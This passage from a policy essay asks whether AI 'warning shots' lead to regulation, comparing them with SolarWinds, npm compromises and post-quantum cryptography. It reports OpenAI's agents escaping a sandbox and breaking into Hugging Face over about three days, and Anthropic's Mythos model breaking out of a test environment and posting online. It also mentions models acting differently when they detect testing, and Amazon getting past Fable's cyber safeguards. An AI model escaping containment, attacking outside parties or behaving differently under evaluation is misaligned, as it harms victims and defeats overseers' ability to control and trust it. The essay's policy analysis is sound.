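Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" for an incident that falls short of catastrophe but raises concern about worse ones. (AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) quotes a stricter definition that requires a global catastrophe, which no AI incident has come near.) Many have long expected strong rules to become possible only after such an incident. Officials find it hard to justify costly rules against a danger that has never materialised. After an accident, they no longer have to rely on a forecast.

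Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some security experts had said it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act. Peter Wallich, who used to work for Britain's AI Security Institute, told them that the Hugging Face attack was "a clear warning shot" and that people had often dismissed misaligned AI as science fiction.

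Three Mile Island offers limited encouragement as a precedent. The partial meltdown at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant in 1979 did too little harm to measure. AI Impacts says it reinforced a tightening of safety regulation that was already under way, and power companies had cancelled many planned reactors before it happened. Birkland says the industry presented the accident to Congress as a success because the backup systems had worked. AI developers could make a similar argument about the July incident, since Hugging Face detected the agents and the damage was limited.

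Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is a mistake to hope for warning shots. They argue that people learn from an accident only if they already have some idea of the danger it points to. If an AI system caused deaths in several hospitals, the first reports might blame a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators found the cause, most people would have made up their minds or lost interest.

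The reactions to the July attack partly support this. Nobody seriously disputed that AI agents had done it, but people drew the lessons they were already inclined to draw. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who had long called for AI regulation, demanded compulsory testing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for open models without restrictions, because his staff had turned to a Chinese model after closed American ones refused to help them analyse the attack. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, thought governments were more likely to restrict open models. All three views appear in Kahn and Forlini's article, published the day after OpenAI's disclosure.

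People can also become alarmed about the wrong thing. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that preceded Europe's turn against genetically modified crops, although the disease had very little to do with such crops.

The campaigners also object that it is callous to hope for an accident because it would be politically useful. Few people would admit to hoping for one, but the objection also applies to officials who can foresee a harm, could prevent it at a reasonable cost, and wait. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the expert report behind SB 53, argues that policy can rest on sound prediction as well as observed harm. It points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

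They also acknowledge the case for patience, drawing on what an international scientific report on AI safety calls the "evidence dilemma". Early rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

Both camps want proposals drafted before an accident. They disagree mainly about whether strong rules can pass without one, and New York's experience supports those who doubt it. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said on X that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Bores and explains that the thresholds in the New York and California laws are too high to cover such an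 incident. LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, also concludes that state reporting laws arguably did not apply.

Legislators acted before the first serious accident, but their laws probably did not cover it. The incident also gives little support to the hope that warning shots lead to stronger laws, because Congress has not passed any in the more than four months since.

### A few companies or millions of publishers

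npm's rules had to work for a vast number of people, many of them volunteers. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, which should make rules for them much quicker to introduce. The White House could get six of the most important companies to agree on dates in one meeting.

The government can also compel AI developers to act quickly. In June 2026, Amazon found a way around the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. According to Kahn and Forlini, the government put temporary export controls on Fable and the related Mythos model, which forced Anthropic to switch both off for everyone. Officials lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. The government was responding to a demonstrated weakness rather than an attack with victims. On the day the SolarWinds attack was disclosed, the government told users to disconnect Orion,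 but it took years to require anything of software makers.

A small industry of rich companies is also better able to shape its own rules, as Bores says happened in New York. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has instead accused leading developers of wanting complicated safety rules that smaller competitors could not follow. Volunteer maintainers had no comparable influence over npm, although they could refuse to cooperate.

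Having few developers to persuade helps only with the models themselves. Vast numbers of businesses and individuals decide what an agent may read, delete or buy, and anyone can publish an add-on. Getting all of them to limit permissions or use sandboxes looks much more like the problem npm faced. American rules also would not reach the Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.

### A foreign attacker or the developer's own agents

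Russian intelligence attacked SolarWinds, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. This difference makes it easier to argue for rules on developers. In July, unlike after NotPetya, there was no foreign enemy to punish, and the company that ran the test was also the one that could prevent a repeat.

But it makes incidents easier to hide. FireEye, a victim of the SolarWinds attack, had good reason to investigate and warn others. When an agent escapes its sandbox but stays inside the developer's systems, outsiders may never hear of it, and an incident that stays secret cannot open a policy window. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

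Timothy Laseter, a business professor quoted by Buie-Moltz, worries that under strict rules companies might conceal problems if a report could lead to punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker points to product recalls, where companies have reasons to come forward but also face consequences if they do nothing. Parker's model seems better. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, reported it to the police and was investigating it, so OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence of what a developer would do if nobody else had noticed.

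### AI changes faster than purchasing rules

American agencies' first deadline for collecting forms from software sellers came three and a half years after the SolarWinds disclosure. AI can change a lot in a third of that time. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues repeated the international report's finding that AI models could not independently carry out programming or research projects lasting several days. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agents spent about three days breaking into another company.

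The rapid pace of change in AI counts against detailed technical rules that officials would need years to write. Requirements to report incidents or allow outside audits stay useful longer because they do not depend on what a particular model can do. Opponents of regulation can also cite the pace of change to argue for waiting, as Senator Cruz did when he warned against legislating in haste. That argument would be stronger if AI were likely to stabilize soon.

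Rapid progress may help advocates by bringing incidents closer together. In Kingdon's interviews, people mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after two dramatic crashes within a year. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Kahn and Forlini that the July attack might not lead to regulation on its own, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American officials.

### Can one recover from the first severe accident?

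Software companies and registries mostly improved security by fixing weaknesses that attackers had already exploited. This worked tolerably well because people could recover from almost every attack. Agencies could disconnect Orion, and npm restored safe versions of keyv's packages on the same day. If an AI system helped someone release a dangerous virus, or escaped and kept copying itself, there might be no comparable way to undo the damage.

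This difference is the strongest reason not to copy the software industry's approach. Its weight depends on how likely such an accident is, and experts disagree widely about that. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts think the more speculative risks are decades away, while others thought in 2025 that society-wide harm could come within months.

The escapes of 2026 are some evidence that developers can get warning before a severe AI accident. Some early writers on AI risk expected none, because they thought a capable system with bad aims would behave well until nobody could stop it. The escapes gave developers a chance to learn with little harm done, but later accidents may not be as mild.

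### The incidents that led nowhere

People remember SolarWinds partly because an executive order followed it. Anyone who studies only such cases will overestimate how often incidents lead to rules. In-toto's survey of 30 earlier compromises gives a better idea of the usual result, although it did not measure political effects. When the SolarWinds news broke, the US government still had no general rule on how suppliers should protect their builds and updates.

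AI has a similar list. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes several cases that drew much less attention than the Hugging Face attack:

- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work in a series of break-ins.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records.
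- In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages.

The Mexican case did much more measurable harm than the July attack. The essay suggests that people took the July attack seriously partly because a leading developer said publicly that it mattered, whereas Anthropic mentioned the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page document. That may be part of the explanation, but Anthropic also announced the Chinese hacking campaign prominently, and newspapers put it on their front pages. The main response in Washington was still a single congressional hearing that also covered other technologies.

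Who can be blamed may matter more. In the Chinese and Mexican cases, human criminals or spies chose the targets, so officials could treat AI as one more tool. The Mythos escape had no human attacker, but apparently no outside victim either. The Hugging Face attack also had no human attacker, but it did have an outside victim, so the developer was the obvious party to hold responsible. This explanation is a guess that fits four cases, and the next few incidents could easily refute it.

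People also tend to forget rules that no accident prompted, such as the American SBOM requirement for medical devices and the EU's AI Act. This makes incidents seem more influential than they are.

### Post-quantum cryptography

The clearest example of preparing for a harm before it happens comes from computer security itself. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the main methods of public-key cryptography, on which secure websites and software signatures depend. Nobody has built such a machine, and no quantum attack on encryption in everyday use is known. Yet NIST invited proposals for replacements in December 2016, received 82, and published the first three standards in August 2024.

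Google's Chrome browser began using post-quantum encryption by default on desktop computers in 2024. The National Security Agency (NSA) had announced in 2022 that most new equipment for national security systems would have to support post-quantum methods from January 2027. The White House set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to these methods.

Several conditions made this possible. Shor's result was a mathematical proof, so experts agreed on which methods would fail and what kind of machine would break them, and disagreed only about when. Governments and companies also had a reason to act before the machine existed, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer is available. NIST had run two earlier public competitions for cryptographic standards and knew how to organise another. The change costs money, but no company has to give up a profitable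 product, and the government is a large enough customer to insist that its suppliers switch.

Researchers could also test the replacements by attacking them. In 2022, they broke two prominent candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, with ordinary computers, before NIST had standardized either.

TUF and reproducible builds also existed before the attacks that made them famous, but no major customer demanded them and few companies adopted them. Getting safeguards widely adopted seems to require a buyer or regulator willing to insist on them, whether before or after an incident.

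The post-quantum standards may prove useful sooner than planned, because of AI rather than quantum computers. By early December 2026, unreleased AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, says that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and that both companies now plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. The Jerusalem Post reports that the US government believes the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". If NIST had waited for a quantum attack, there would be no finished replacement to switch to.

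AI safety meets only some of the same conditions. Experts do not agree on how a severe accident would happen, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Limits on model capability would also threaten what developers sell. Sandboxes, restricted permissions and monitoring are closer to the post-quantum case, because developers already know how to build them and they are worth having whichever forecast turns out to be right. NIST took almost eight years between its call for proposals and its first post-quantum standards, and AI developers are unlikely to have that long.
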